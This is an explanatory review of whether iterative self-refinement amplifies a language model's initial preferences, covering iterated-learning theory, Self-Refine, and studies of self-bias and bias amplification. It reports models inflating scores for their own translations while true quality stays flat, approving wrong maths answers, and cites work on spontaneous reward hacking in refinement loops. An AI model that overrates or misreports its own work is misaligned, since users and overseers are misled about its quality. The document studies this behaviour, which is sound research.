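# Does Self-Refinement Amplify a Language Model's Initial Preferences, and When Does Self-Feedback Help?

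## What is self-refinement, and what would it mean for it to amplify a preference?

In self-refinement, a language model writes an output, criticises it and rewrites it, usually for several rounds. The model's weights, the numbers set by training, do not change. People use the technique on essays, translations, program code and mathematics, hoping that a second or third attempt will be better than the first. But because the same model is both writer and critic, each round may push the text further towards whatever the model favoured at the start, and whatever it favoured only weakly may drop out. Whether that happens depends on how the loop works and on what "favoured" means.

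### How a model produces text

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it turns the text so far into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, appends it and starts again. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, gives an example: after "The study found that", a model might assign 8% to "participants", 6% to "women", 5% to "men" and 3% to "students", with the rest spread over thousands of other tokens. The pick is usually a random draw weighted by these probabilities, so the same prompt can yield different texts on different runs. The probability of a whole text y, given a prompt x, is the product of the steps:

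p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

A setting called temperature (τ) changes the probabilities before each draw by raising each one to the power 1/τ and rescaling. Among Barolo's four words alone, "participants" gets 36% of the draws and "students" 14% at τ = 1. At τ = 0.5, the shares are 48% and 7%. Lowering the temperature shifts draws from the weak option to the strong one, which is the pattern that people suspect in self-refinement. But the user sets the temperature, and the arithmetic doesn't imply that a round of criticism has the same effect.

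On this view, a preference is a model's tendency to produce some kinds of output more often than others. A single output is weak evidence of this tendency, so measuring its strength requires sampling many.

### The loop, step by step

Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024), in *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, a survey of methods for getting better text out of a trained model, break any refinement algorithm into an initial generator, a source of information about the draft, a refiner that uses this information, and a stopping condition. The information may come from outside, as when a compiler reports an error, or from the model itself. The version that later experiments mostly build on comes from Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*. There one model M fills every role and only the prompt changes. With ‖ for joining texts end to end, the steps are these:

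1. The model writes a draft from the task x and a prompt for generation: y₀ = M(p_gen ‖ x).
2. It writes feedback on the current version: fb_t = M(p_fb ‖ x ‖ y_t).
3. The loop stops if it has reached a fixed number of rounds, or if the feedback contains a signal to stop, such as a high enough score.
4. Otherwise the model rewrites, with everything so far in its prompt: y_{t+1} = M(p_refine ‖ x ‖ y₀ ‖ fb₀ ‖ … ‖ y_t ‖ fb_t). Then back to step 2.

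The feedback prompt includes worked examples of the criticism the designers wanted, each pointing to a particular phrase and proposing a particular change. Madaan and colleagues allowed at most four rounds and used the last rewrite as the result. They reported an average gain of about 20 percentage points across seven tasks.

In one of their logs, GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, turned a glowing restaurant review into a very negative one. The original reads "The food was amazing, I loved it!!" GPT-4's draft called the food "atrocious" and added "I absolutely hated it!" In its feedback, GPT-4 acknowledged that this was already very negative but still asked for a more negative version. In the first rewrite, the food became "so abysmal, it was a nightmare to even taste it!", and the customer regretted every bite. GPT-4 again agreed that the text was very negative and again asked for more.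 The second rewrite opened with "absolutely revolting". GPT-4 then mistakenly criticized positive words such as "amazing" and "loved it", which came from the customer's original review.

The task called for negativity, so the change from "atrocious" to "revolting" over two rounds shows the model following instructions, perhaps too far. It isn't evidence of a growing preference. Testing for a preference of the model's own requires a task that doesn't specify a direction.

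### Choices in the design of a loop

Methods called self-refinement differ in ways that affect what their results can show, including how they handle a bad rewrite. Self-Refine normally accepts every rewrite. When inventing acronyms, where quality goes up and down between rewrites, it instead picks the version the model scored highest. In one run, four successive acronyms scored 11, 17, 12 and 17 out of 25. *Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) applies selection at every round, replacing the old text only if the model scores the rewrite higher.

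Under that rule the recorded score cannot fall, even if the text gets worse. Suppose the model's scores contain some random error and its rewrites are, on average, no better than the text they replace. The loop keeps the rewrites that score high by chance and discards the rest, so the recorded score still rises. A rising self-score is therefore much weaker evidence of improvement in a loop with selection than in one that keeps every rewrite.

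Loops also differ in how much history the prompts include. In Self-Refine, the rewriting prompt contains all earlier drafts and feedback so that the model can avoid repeating mistakes, while the feedback prompt contains only the task and the current draft. Xu and colleagues supply only the latest text or feedback at each step. Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, varied the history in an essay-editing loop. They gave the writer and the judge one or three earlier rounds each, in all four combinations, which separates the effect of the history's length from the effect of sharing it. With GPT-3.5, an older and weaker OpenAI model, whether the two shared the same history mattered more than how long it was.

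The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes refinement during use, which leaves a model's weights fixed, from optimisation, which updates them. With fixed weights, the loop changes only the text, and a new conversation starts from the same model as before. A self-training loop changes the model itself. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) ran such loops in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, training each model on text from its predecessor. In some runs they restarted from the original model at every cycle, so only the text carried anything forward. In others they kept training the latest model.

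*When LLMs Modify Themselves* (Stroganov, 2026) studies an intermediate case, in which the weights stay fixed but the model rewrites its own system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of every conversation. An early change therefore shapes all later rounds. Findings from one of these set-ups may not apply to another, so they would need to be tested again there.

### Three things that go by the name of preference

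The first is a preference in rating. A model asked to score texts may favour long ones, or its own. We can measure this preference as the average gap between the model's scores and those from a trusted source. Xu and colleagues call this gap self-bias when the text is the model's own. Amplification means that the gap widens over the rounds, maintenance means that it stays level, and decay means that it shrinks.

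A second sense of "preference" covers the values or traits that a model expresses, such as honesty, flattery or gloom. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) borrows a distinction from economics between stated preferences, the principles a model gives when asked general questions, and revealed preferences, the choices it makes in concrete situations. The two can differ in models, as they do in people, so a self-refinement loop might strengthen one without changing the other.

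For traits, Roe and colleagues supply a definition with numbers in it. A separate model, GPT-4o-mini, scores each response for the trait on a scale from 1 to 100. If s(M) is the resulting score of model M, and M_seed is the model in which the researchers first planted the trait, then the change at cycle j is

Δ_j = s(M_j) − s(M_seed)

and a run counts as amplification if Δ_j reaches 15 points or more at cycle 4 or later. They set the bar there to stay above the noise of the scoring. Decay is a fall in the score, and maintenance is a score that stays roughly constant. The same subtraction works for self-refinement if one puts rounds in place of cycles and the first draft in place of the seed model.

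The last kind of preference is a commitment to an answer the model has already given. When Madaan and colleagues ran Self-Refine on school mathematics problems, ChatGPT's feedback amounted to "everything looks good" 94% of the time, yet about a quarter of its first answers were wrong. Even if every objection had been to a wrong answer, about three-quarters of the wrong answers would have passed. The strength of a commitment is the share of repeated samples that give that answer. If 60% of first drafts say "12" and 80% do after three rounds of refinement, the loop has amplified the answer, whether or not 12 is correct. If the share stays near 60%, that is maintenance, and if it drops, that is decay. A single run can't distinguish these cases because it shows only whether the model kept or changed its answer.

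### The claim under test

The claim is that strong initial preferences grow over the rounds and weak ones fade. If s₀ is a preference's strength before the loop and s_t is its strength after t rounds, both on a scale from 0 to 1, then there should be a dividing point c such that s_t > s₀ when s₀ > c, and s_t < s₀ when s₀ < c.

This is a narrower claim than "self-refinement changes what a model writes", and it has a natural rival. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, had models rewrite a text, pass the result on to a fresh copy and repeat this for 50 generations, with no criticism at any point. They then fitted a straight line that predicts a property of the last text, such as its positivity, from the same property of the first:

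final = I + s · initial

With a slope s between 0 and 1, every starting point moves towards the same value, I / (1 − s). High starters come down and low starters come up. The claim about strong and weak preferences needs the reverse, a slope above 1 around the dividing point. Take a slope of 0.4 and an intercept of 0.3: a start at 0.7 ends at 0.58, and a start at 0.3 ends at 0.42. With a slope of 1.4 and an intercept of −0.2, the same two starts end at 0.78 and 0.22. (On a bounded scale the line must flatten near the ends, so the real curve would look more like an S.)

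If such a graph is to test whether self-refinement amplifies a model's preferences, each point has to be a preference of the model, with its starting strength measured from the model's own first drafts. In the telephone chains, each point is instead a text by a human author. Those chains may converge on a value the model favours, so their convergence is compatible with the model imposing its taste on other people's writing.

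### What an experiment would have to include

A test for amplification would first measure the strength of a model's preference before any criticism, over many samples and preferably through choices. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) had twenty models carry out the tasks they picked and found that preferences get stronger as models become more capable, so each model needs its own baseline. The test should also let a model express no preference. *Mind the Gap* (2026) describes a test on moral dilemmas in which a model may answer "equal" or "depends". Without that option, a model with no leaning must still pick a side, and an effect of the wording can be mistaken for a weak preference.

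If a researcher sorts preferences into strong and weak using a noisy first measurement, some will be labeled strong only by chance, and these will look weaker at the next measurement even if self-refinement has no effect. The researcher should therefore use one batch of samples to sort the preferences and another to measure the baseline.

The experiment would then track every round with a measure that stays outside the loop. Stroganov's design comes fairly close to this. He logged the value words in every version of the system prompts that six models wrote for themselves. For comparison, he asked five of those models neutral questions about their values, without the prompts or the loop. He also ran a blind audit in which a judge compared answers produced under an older and a newer prompt, in both orders, and he counted a verdict only if the judge chose the same answer both times. However,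 the judge was the same model that had written the prompts, and as Stroganov notes, the value measurements cover the wording of the prompts, which may not match the models' behavior.

The easiest part of the experiment to leave out is a control group that rewrites without self-criticism. Madaan and colleagues included one when they measured quality. When asked to make code faster, ChatGPT succeeded with 27.5% of programs with specific feedback and 24.8% with no feedback. When asked to reverse the sentiment of reviews, it scored 43.2 with specific feedback and 0 with none. *Improving Preference Alignment of LLM with Inference-Free Self-Refinement*, by Ma, Tian and colleagues, reports that a fixed instruction to refine can improve a model's output without specific feedback, and even without a first draft. So if a trait grows over five rounds of criticism, the growth may come from the criticism,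 from repeated rewriting, or just from the word "improve", and the control is needed to separate these causes. A loop with selection also needs a comparison in which the model picks the best of several fresh drafts using the same scores.

### Higher scores, smoother prose, better work

A loop can produce any of these without the others. In an example from Xu and colleagues, GPT-4 translated a Yoruba sentence about mice that used to have diabetes and no longer do. It reversed the meaning, writing that non-diabetic rats had developed diabetes. On a scale from −25 (worst) to 0 (perfect), the human score and GPT-4's own score for this first version were both −11. After two rewrites, the sentence was tidier and GPT-4 scored it 0, but the human score was still −11 because the translation still said the animals had developed diabetes instead of recovering from it.

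The three outcomes bear on the claim differently. A higher self-score reflects the model's own ratings, and selection alone can produce it. Smoother prose may well be an amplified trait, if the model favored fluent text from the start. When GPT-3.5 edited essays for Pan and colleagues, grammar and punctuation was the only criterion on which the model's scores and human readers' scores kept rising together. To tell whether the work has become better, someone has to check it against the source.

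## Why might repetition strengthen strong preferences and remove weak ones?

One explanation comes from research on how human languages change. Children learn a language from people who were once learners too, so a slight bias in how people learn can affect the language again in every generation. *Iterated Learning* (Smith, 2025) defines iterated learning as acquiring knowledge or behaviour by observing others who acquired it in the same way. The psychologist Frederic Bartlett ran early experiments of this kind in 1932, in which one participant reproduced a story or picture from memory and the next worked from that reproduction. Perez and colleagues' telephone chains used language models instead of human participants. Self-refinement resembles both in that each version of the text starts from the one before.

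Whether such a chain exaggerates a bias or merely reveals it depends on how each learner chooses between the possibilities.

### Sampling and maximising

Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, assume learners who hold a probability for every hypothesis and revise it by Bayes' rule:

P(h | d) ∝ P(d | h) · P(h)

Here h is a hypothesis, such as a language, and d is the data, such as a few utterances. The prior, P(h), is the probability a learner gives h before hearing any data, and represents all the learner's biases, whatever their origin. The likelihood, P(d | h), is the probability of the data if h is right. The posterior, P(h | d), is the probability the learner gives h after hearing the data. Each learner picks a hypothesis and produces new data from it. The next learner has the same prior and sees only those new data.

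A learner who *samples* picks at random, in proportion to the posterior. Griffiths and Kalish proved that a chain of samplers reproduces the prior: after enough generations, the chance that a learner speaks language h is simply P(h). To see why the chain stays there, suppose one learner's language is a draw from the prior. The data that this learner produces then have the overall distribution P(d), and the next learner picks h with probability

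Σ_d P(h | d) · P(d) = P(h)

The chain also reaches the same end point from any starting point, as long as every language can eventually give rise to every other. The first learner's data enter only once, while the prior influences every step. The amount of data passed between learners affects how quickly the chain reaches the end point, but doesn't change the end point.

A learner who *maximises* always picks the hypothesis with the highest posterior, and here the result is different. Griffiths and Kalish work through a case with two languages, A and B, which agree about half of all objects. Each learner hears one utterance, and speakers make a mistake 5% of the time. Suppose the prior for A is 0.60. When the utterance concerns an object on which the languages agree, it carries no information, so the learner falls back on the prior. A sampler then picks A 60% of the time, but a maximiser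 picks it every time. As a result, a maximiser taught by a speaker of B switches to A in 52.5% of cases, and one taught by a speaker of A switches to B in only 2.5%. Their formulas give these long-run shares of A:

| Prior for A | Samplers | Maximisers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.95 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 0.96 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

For maximisers, a bias of 51% has the same effect as one of 90%. What counts is which language comes first.

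Dowman, Kirby and Griffiths, in *Innateness and Culture in the Evolution of Language*, found the same with more options. Their languages assign each of four meanings to one of four classes, giving 256 languages, and the prior slightly favours regular ones. The four languages that put every meaning in the same class have a combined prior probability of 2.3%. Among maximisers, their share rises to 58% when learners hear ten utterances and 84% when they hear three. The 24 completely irregular languages fall from 8% to almost nothing. Languages with a single exception rise from 21% to 36% with ten utterances but fall to 16% with three, so a preference that isn't the strongest can grow or shrink depending on how much data learners receive.

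### Ren and colleagues' model for language models

In 2024, Ren, Guo and colleagues, in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, applied this mathematics to language models that work on their own output. The prior, P₀(h), is now what a model favours given its instructions, before it sees any examples. A hypothesis may be explicit, such as a rule the model writes down, or hidden, such as a taste for concise answers. Each generation has three phases:

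1. Imitation: a fresh copy of the model learns from the previous copy's output and forms a posterior.
2. Interaction: the model carries out a task or receives feedback, which rules out some hypotheses. H_eff is the set that survives.
3. Transmission: the model picks the likeliest surviving hypothesis and produces new output from it.

Under these assumptions, Ren and colleagues proved that after enough generations all the probability falls on one hypothesis in H_eff. That hypothesis is a peak of the prior, but possibly only a local one, so it may not have the highest prior probability overall. The proof treats the chain as a form of expectation-maximisation, a standard statistical procedure that alternates between filling in missing data and choosing the best hypothesis for the completed data.

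The interaction phase changes where the chain ends without weakening the prior. Ren and colleagues show this by simulating ideal Bayesian learners who name four objects: a blue circle, a blue box, a red circle and a red box. The prior favours languages with short descriptions, and the shortest uses one name for everything. Without interaction, that language takes over. When the learners also play a game in which a listener must identify the object from its name, ambiguous languages fail. The chain then settles on systematic languages, in which one part of the name gives the colour and another the shape. These have the highest prior among the unambiguous languages.

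If self-criticism acts in this way and the critic reliably rejects false answers, the loop would end on the true answer the model most prefers. It could instead end on a false answer if the critic missed some.

All this requires a model that maximises. Ren and colleagues argue that language models do so through in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from examples in the prompt with no change to its weights. With many examples, nearly all the posterior probability falls on one hypothesis, so a sampler will almost always pick the same one as a maximiser. But this only describes a single generation. Griffiths and Kalish's result for samplers holds for any amount of data, so a sampler that is almost certain at every step still ends up at the prior, only more slowly, because the rare exceptions determine where the chain settles. So near-certainty does not establish that a model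 will exaggerate its prior.

### Do language models sample or maximise?

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, assumed that GPT-4 samples its answers. They ran 100 chains of 12 steps at a temperature of 1, with the weights fixed. In one task, GPT-4 saw the results of 10 coin flips and predicted the number of heads in 100 more. It then saw 10 new flips simulated at the predicted rate and made another prediction. Most chains ended near all heads or all tails. Zhu and Griffiths interpreted this pattern as GPT-4's prior about coins, and similar experiments with people had produced similar results.

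Cui and Yu (2025) offer chance variation as another explanation in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*. Suppose a model has no prior expectation about a coin and repeats the proportion it has just seen, so after 7 heads in 10 flips it predicts 70 in 100. If the next 10 flips are sampled at that rate, the number of heads will vary by chance around 7, and the next prediction will match the new proportion. Eventually a round comes up all heads or all tails, and every later round repeats that result. A chain of rounds that starts with 7 heads has a 70% chance of ending at all heads and a 30% chance of ending at all tails. A single chain might therefore look like a moderate preference growing into certainty, even though the average over many chains stays at 70% heads.

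To separate the two explanations, Cui and Yu started chains from different points. A sampler should reach the same distribution from any starting point, while a model that repeats proportions should give results that depend on where it started. On the coin task, GPT-4o-mini's results depended on the starting point almost exactly as the formula for repeated proportions predicts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B behaved like samplers, and none of them ended at the extremes. GPT-4o always drifted to all heads, apparently because it avoided predicting zero heads. When the task was to guess a man's lifespan from his current age, every model behaved like a sampler.

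The results cover only models from 2024, tested on two small tasks at a temperature of 1. They still rule out assuming that language models maximise in general, since the same model can maximise on one task but not the other. They also show that a chain can polarise even when the model has no underlying preference.

### What Ren and colleagues found

In Ren and colleagues' main experiment, a model must infer from examples which objects turn on a light. It writes a rule that marks each object as "on", "off" or "undetermined", then makes up new examples that fit the rule. The next copy of the model sees those examples and writes its own rule. With five objects, there are 243 possible rules. Over the generations, the probability concentrated almost entirely on one rule, and it did so faster at lower temperatures.

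To test whether a bias steered this convergence, Ren and colleagues introduced one. They renamed the last object "screen" and added the sentence "Turn off the screen after the experiment" to the instructions. The sentence is irrelevant to the puzzle but makes the word "off" more likely after "screen". They varied its wording and position to create six strengths of bias. When the examples gave only weak evidence about the screen, the probability of "off" rose to nearly 1 at five of the six strengths, but stronger evidence limited the rise.

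A further test added feedback. Each run began with eight examples that fit a rule with the screen "off" and another rule equally well. In one condition, the model checked its own rule against these examples in every generation and revised it, as in self-refinement. In another, a program did the checking. The table gives the number of original examples that the last rule explained and the share of runs that ended with the screen "off".

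| Model | No checking | Checking by the model | Checking by a program |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, older version | 4.8 of 8; 70% | 7.0 of 8; 40% | 7.7 of 8; 80% |
| GPT-3.5, newer version | 5.6 of 8; 80% | 6.6 of 8; 95% | 7.4 of 8; 100% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 6.4 of 8; 90% | 7.0 of 8; 60% | 7.5 of 8; 90% |

Checking made the rules more accurate for all three models, and the program did better than the models did. Self-checking affected the bias less consistently: compared with no checking, it lowered the share of "off" by 30 percentage points for two models and raised it by 15 for the third. Ren and colleagues conclude that every method amplified the bias to some extent, but these figures cover only ten puzzles and have no starting share to compare with. They also don't support a claim that self-criticism adds to a bias, since it seems to have reduced the bias in two of the three models.

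In their other in-context experiment, Ren and colleagues tested a preference the model already had. Language models favour common words, so the researchers had a model invent acronyms and counted how many were ordinary English words. The model started from 20 examples and wrote 20 more in each generation, working from its previous output. When 10% of the first examples were ordinary words, the share rose to 44%. When the share started at 20%, it rose to 94%, and when it started at 50%, it rose to 96%.

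Samplers could also produce this result, even though it looks like strong amplification. If the model would choose ordinary words about 95% of the time without any examples, then the chain has only returned to the model's prior. As in the telephone chains, the starting points weren't the model's own, so we can't tell from this result whether the chain went past the prior.

The acronym experiment shows the effect of a filter. When only acronyms that weren't ordinary words could serve as examples for the next generation, a starting share of 50% stayed at 50%, and one of 10% rose to just 22%. Ren and colleagues also noticed that filtering for one property didn't stop others from drifting. Similarly, a critic that looks only for factual errors could let a preference for long or chatty answers grow.

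In their last experiment, they changed the model's weights by training Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, over several rounds on its own responses, with another model judging which were more helpful. The responses kept getting longer. Telling the judge to prefer concise answers slowed the growth, but demanding too much brevity made the answers less helpful. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) also extends iterated learning from prompting to training, and predicts that some properties will change direction instead of moving steadily.

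### A critic with the same tastes as the writer

Selection by a critic can also sharpen preferences, without any Bayesian reasoning. Suppose a model opens 50% of its essays with an anecdote, 30% with a definition and 20% with a quotation. Suppose also that a critic with the same preferences endorses each kind of opening at the same rate as the model uses it. Out of 100 drafts, the critic endorses 25 of the 50 anecdotes, 9 of the 30 definitions and 4 of the 20 quotations. Of the 38 endorsed drafts, about 66% open with an anecdote, 24% with a definition and 11% with a quotation.

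If these shares become the probabilities for both writer and critic in the next round, the result is 0.87, 0.11 and 0.02. One more round brings the anecdote to 0.98. In general, where p_i is the probability of option i and p_i′ is its probability one round later,

p_i′ = p_i² / Σ_j p_j²

Squaring and rescaling a set of probabilities is equivalent to applying a temperature of 0.5. Two rounds are equivalent to a temperature of 0.25, and three to 0.125.

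Dividing both sides by p_i shows which options grow. The ratio p_i′ / p_i is p_i / Σ_j p_j², so an option grows only if

p_i > Σ_j p_j²

The sum on the right is the chance that the critic endorses a randomly chosen draft. In the example it is 0.38, so the anecdote is strong and the other two are weak, even though the definition is a fairly common choice. With only two options, the condition reduces to p_i > 0.5.

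With more options, the threshold between strong and weak preferences can change between rounds. If one option starts at 0.40, another at 0.35 and five at 0.05 each, the threshold, which is the sum of the squared probabilities, is 0.295, so the top two options both count as strong. After one round they are at 0.54 and 0.42, and the threshold has risen to 0.47. The second option is now weak, and it falls to 0.37 in the next round. A preference can therefore grow at first and still disappear eventually, so an experiment that stops after one round may get the direction wrong.

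The critic's tastes need not match the writer's. If the critic endorses option i with probability e_i, then

p_i′ = p_i · e_i / Σ_j p_j · e_j

and an option grows when its endorsement rate is above average. Griffiths and Kalish use an equation of this kind for populations of speakers, in which a language spreads if its speakers' fitness exceeds the mean. (The breeder's equation, which predicts how far a trait moves under selection, is a relative.) If every e_i is the same, it cancels and p_i′ = p_i, so nothing changes. This holds whether the critic endorses nine drafts in ten or one in ten, provided it treats all options alike. A critic with endorsement rates of 0.20, 0.30 and 0.50 would nearly erase the writer's preference for anecdotes, leaving shares of 0.34, 0.31 and 0.34.

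When ChatGPT gave feedback on school mathematics, it approved nearly every answer, which is close to endorsing all answers equally. By this arithmetic, such feedback can do little to change how strongly a model prefers an answer, right or wrong.

### How well do these models fit self-refinement?

The worked example assumes that accepted drafts set the next round's probabilities. In self-refinement the model's weights stay fixed, so drafts can affect those probabilities only through the text in the prompt, and this effect may be weak or absent. The table shows the share of essays that open with an anecdote under three assumptions.

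| What changes between rounds | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writer's and critic's probabilities | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Writer's probabilities only | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Neither | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.66 |

In the bottom row, the writer makes a new proposal each round from its original probabilities, and the loop keeps the old draft unless the critic endorses the new one. The preference gets stronger but stops at 0.66, and the quotation's share never falls below 0.11. So even with fixed weights and a like-minded critic, amplification can be either limited or runaway. An experiment would need to run for more than a round or two to distinguish them.

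In loops without selection, the critic affects the text only through its written feedback. Ren and colleagues concede that this doesn't fit their theory directly, since their learners pass on examples, not evaluations. They suggest counting the evaluation as part of the data. That may work when the feedback describes a good text, but it works less well when the feedback calls for more of some quality, as when GPT-4's feedback repeatedly called for a more negative restaurant review. Iterated learning pulls a text towards the model's preferences, while repeated calls for "more" could push it past them.

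The task also stays in the prompt, whereas Griffiths and Kalish's learners see only their predecessor's output. This fixed evidence changes the end point. Samplers would settle on P(h | x), where x is the task, and maximisers would concentrate around the most likely hypothesis given x. The initial preference to measure is therefore the model's preference on that particular task, not its general preference. Repetition can amplify this preference only slightly if the task leaves little room for choice.

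Self-refinement also passes on more information at each step than most iterated learning does. *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure* (Kirby, 2017) describes an experiment in which people passed a drawing along a chain. The drawings became steadily simpler when people had to redraw them from memory, but when the original stayed in view, they changed without losing complexity. A model that rewrites a draft has the whole draft in its context, which should slow any drift towards the model's habits if the comparison with people holds.

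Even chains that carry only the latest text don't always settle. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) had models with fixed weights repeatedly rephrase sentences or translate them into another language and back. Some chains ended up cycling among a few sentences, while others kept producing new ones throughout the experiment. Diversity could rise or fall, depending on the temperature and the first sentence. The chains had no critic, so these results show the effect of repetition alone, which did not reliably remove the less likely options.

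The theory also assumes that all learners share one prior. This may not hold in self-refinement even when the writer and critic are the same model, because they have different prompts and Ren and colleagues define the prior as what the model favours *given* its prompt. Self-Refine puts worked examples in the critic's prompt, so the loop may strengthen the designers' preferences instead of the model's. The outcome is harder to predict when the critic is a different model. *Interindividual Variation Refuses to Go Away* reports that earlier work on chains of unlike learners found that the stronger biases prevail, though not in a simple way. Smith lists mixed groups of learners as an open question.

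Finally, the theorems describe what happens after many generations, but Self-Refine stops after at most four rounds. In Zhu and Griffiths' experiments, GPT-4's guesses about lifespans settled after about two steps, while its guesses about film earnings took about eleven.

With these assumptions relaxed, the theory no longer implies that a self-refinement loop must end with a single option, but it still has testable implications. A preference should grow most when the task leaves the choice open, as with the style of an essay, and least when the prompt contains strong evidence, as the light puzzle suggests. In a loop with selection, a preference should grow only if the critic endorses the favoured option more often than the alternatives, so researchers can predict which options will gain by measuring endorsement rates beforehand. If the model behaves like a sampler and the critic endorses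 every option at the same rate, each option's share after several rounds should match its share in the first drafts.

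## Does a model overrate its own text more with each revision?

In a loop with selection, the model's own scores determine which text is kept, so it matters how a model scores its own work and whether this changes over the rounds. Xu and colleagues ran the main experiment on this question. They put six models through up to ten rounds of refinement, keeping the weights fixed: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Google's Gemini, Meta's LLaMA2 7B, Mixtral 8x7B and DeepSeekMoE 16B. All six date from 2023 or early 2024, and today's models are much stronger.

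The models translated 100 sentences from each of Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo into English, wrote short texts that had to contain about 30 given words, and solved 100 competition math problems. A rewrite replaced the previous text only if the model scored it higher.

### Measuring the gap

Xu and colleagues calculate self-bias as follows:

Bias = (1/n) · Σ_i (E[θ̂_i] − θ_i)

Here n is the number of texts, E[θ̂_i] is the score we expect the model to give text i, and θ_i is the text's true quality. For translations, the model listed the errors in its own text and deducted 1 point for each minor error and 5 for each major one, on a scale from −25 to 0. Having people score every version the same way would have cost too much, so Xu and colleagues mostly estimated true quality with BLEURT, a program that rates a translation by comparing it with a reference translation. They converted its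 ratings to the human scale using 28,125 translations that had both human and BLEURT scores. In the other two tasks, a text scored 1 if it contained all the required words or reached the right answer, and 0 otherwise.

An average of zero can hide a lopsided pattern, such as slight overrating of most texts and severe underrating of a few. Xu and colleagues therefore also report distance skewness, which measures how unevenly the differences x_i = E[θ̂_i] − θ_i lie around a centre γ, in this case zero:

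dSkew = 1 − Σ_{i,j} |x_i − x_j| / Σ_{i,j} |x_i + x_j − 2γ|

If a model overrates two texts by 3 points each, the upper sum is 0 and the skewness is 1. If it overrates one by 3 and underrates the other by 3, both sums are 12 and the skewness is 0.

### What ten rounds did

All six models overrated their own translations, and the bias grew over the rounds of refinement in all four languages. It tended to be lower for GPT-4 and Gemini than for the other four. When Xu and colleagues plotted the scores separately for these two, the models' own ratings rose while the BLEURT scores barely changed.

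To check BLEURT, a graduate student scored 50 of each model's Yoruba translations from before the first round of refinement and 50 from after the tenth.

| Model | Human score | Model's own score | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | −15.0 → −15.1 | −6.92 → −0.52 | 8.06 → 14.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | −22.2 → −21.9 | −2.61 → −0.03 | 19.6 → 21.9 |
| Gemini | −17.3 → −18.3 | −8.92 → −0.72 | 9.62 → 17.6 |

Gemini's starting bias doesn't match its two scores, which differ by about 8.4. GPT-4's skewness rose from 0.452 to 0.692. By the end, GPT-4 deducted about half a point from its average translation, while the student deducted the equivalent of three major errors. The exact size of the gap is uncertain because there was only one annotator and one language. The evidence that the gap grew is stronger, because quality stayed flat according to both the student's scores and BLEURT.

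GPT-3.5 had by far the largest bias at the start and the smallest increase, but its first score was only 2.61 points below the maximum, so the score had hardly any room to rise. We can't tell from the table whether a stronger bias grows faster.

GPT-4's rewrites of the mistranslated sentence about diabetic mice changed its wording without correcting its reversed meaning. "At this point" became "Currently" and then "Presently", and "he added" became "he clarified" and then "he elaborated".

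Such edits do make the English smoother. As GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini revised their translations from Yoruba, their scores for fluency and understandability rose on UniEval, a program trained to rate several aspects of a text. The feedback prompt explicitly listed fluency errors and awkward style among the faults to look for, so the gains don't necessarily reflect the models' own taste. A model with good English and poor Yoruba can also find those faults much more easily than it can notice that a translation reverses the original meaning.

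When the task was to use all the given words, the texts improved. GPT-3.5's share of texts that used every word rose from about 2% to 20% by around the fifth round, and GPT-4's started at about 40%. But the models' estimates of their own progress rose much faster than the true share, which levelled off after the fifth round. On the mathematics problems, bias and skewness rose for GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini.

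Larger model size and external feedback both reduced the bias. Among LLaMA2 models translating from Yoruba, the 70-billion-parameter version stopped getting more biased after the fifth round, while the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions continued to. The external feedback came from InstructScore, a separate model that was given the reference translation and reported the place, type and severity of each error without giving the correct wording. Over five rounds with this feedback, BLEURT scores rose for GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini, and their bias stayed below the level it reached with self-feedback. GPT-4 could fix the mice sentence once feedback based on the reference translation had identified the error, and the sentence's human score improved from −11 to −2 and then −1.

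### Keeping the best of several noisy scores

Xu and colleagues interpret the growing gap as a model's bias towards its own output feeding on itself. But at least part of it may come from selection on noisy scores, which raises the recorded score even when the text gets no better. To see by how much, suppose every version of a text is equally good, and the model's score is the true quality plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The first draft's score is right on average. After one rewrite, the loop keeps whichever of the two versions scored higher, and the higher of two random errors averages 0.56. After ten rewrites the surviving text has the highest of eleven scores:

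| Rounds completed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected inflation | 0 | 0.56 | 0.85 | 1.27 | 1.59 |

A model can overrate its own text more with each revision even if its scores don't favor its own style. Auction theorists call a similar effect the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder is often the one who overestimated the prize the most.

GPT-4's score for its own Yoruba translations rose by 6.4 points in ten rounds. Dividing by 1.59 gives the standard deviation of the scoring noise that would produce this rise by luck alone. It is about 4 points for GPT-4, less than the penalty for one major error, and about 5 for Gemini. Errors of that size seem quite possible when a model scores translations from a language it knows poorly. The estimate is rough because it ignores the ceiling at zero and treats each version's error as independent, although successive versions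 often share most of their wording. To test this explanation, one would need to know how much a model's score varies when it scores the same translation twice, which Xu and colleagues don't report.

The same reasoning works for scores of 1 and 0. Suppose that a text stays wrong throughout and that the model passes it by mistake with probability f each time. Once passed, it stays passed, because no rewrite can score higher. After t rounds, the chance that the model has approved it is

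1 − (1 − f)^(t+1)

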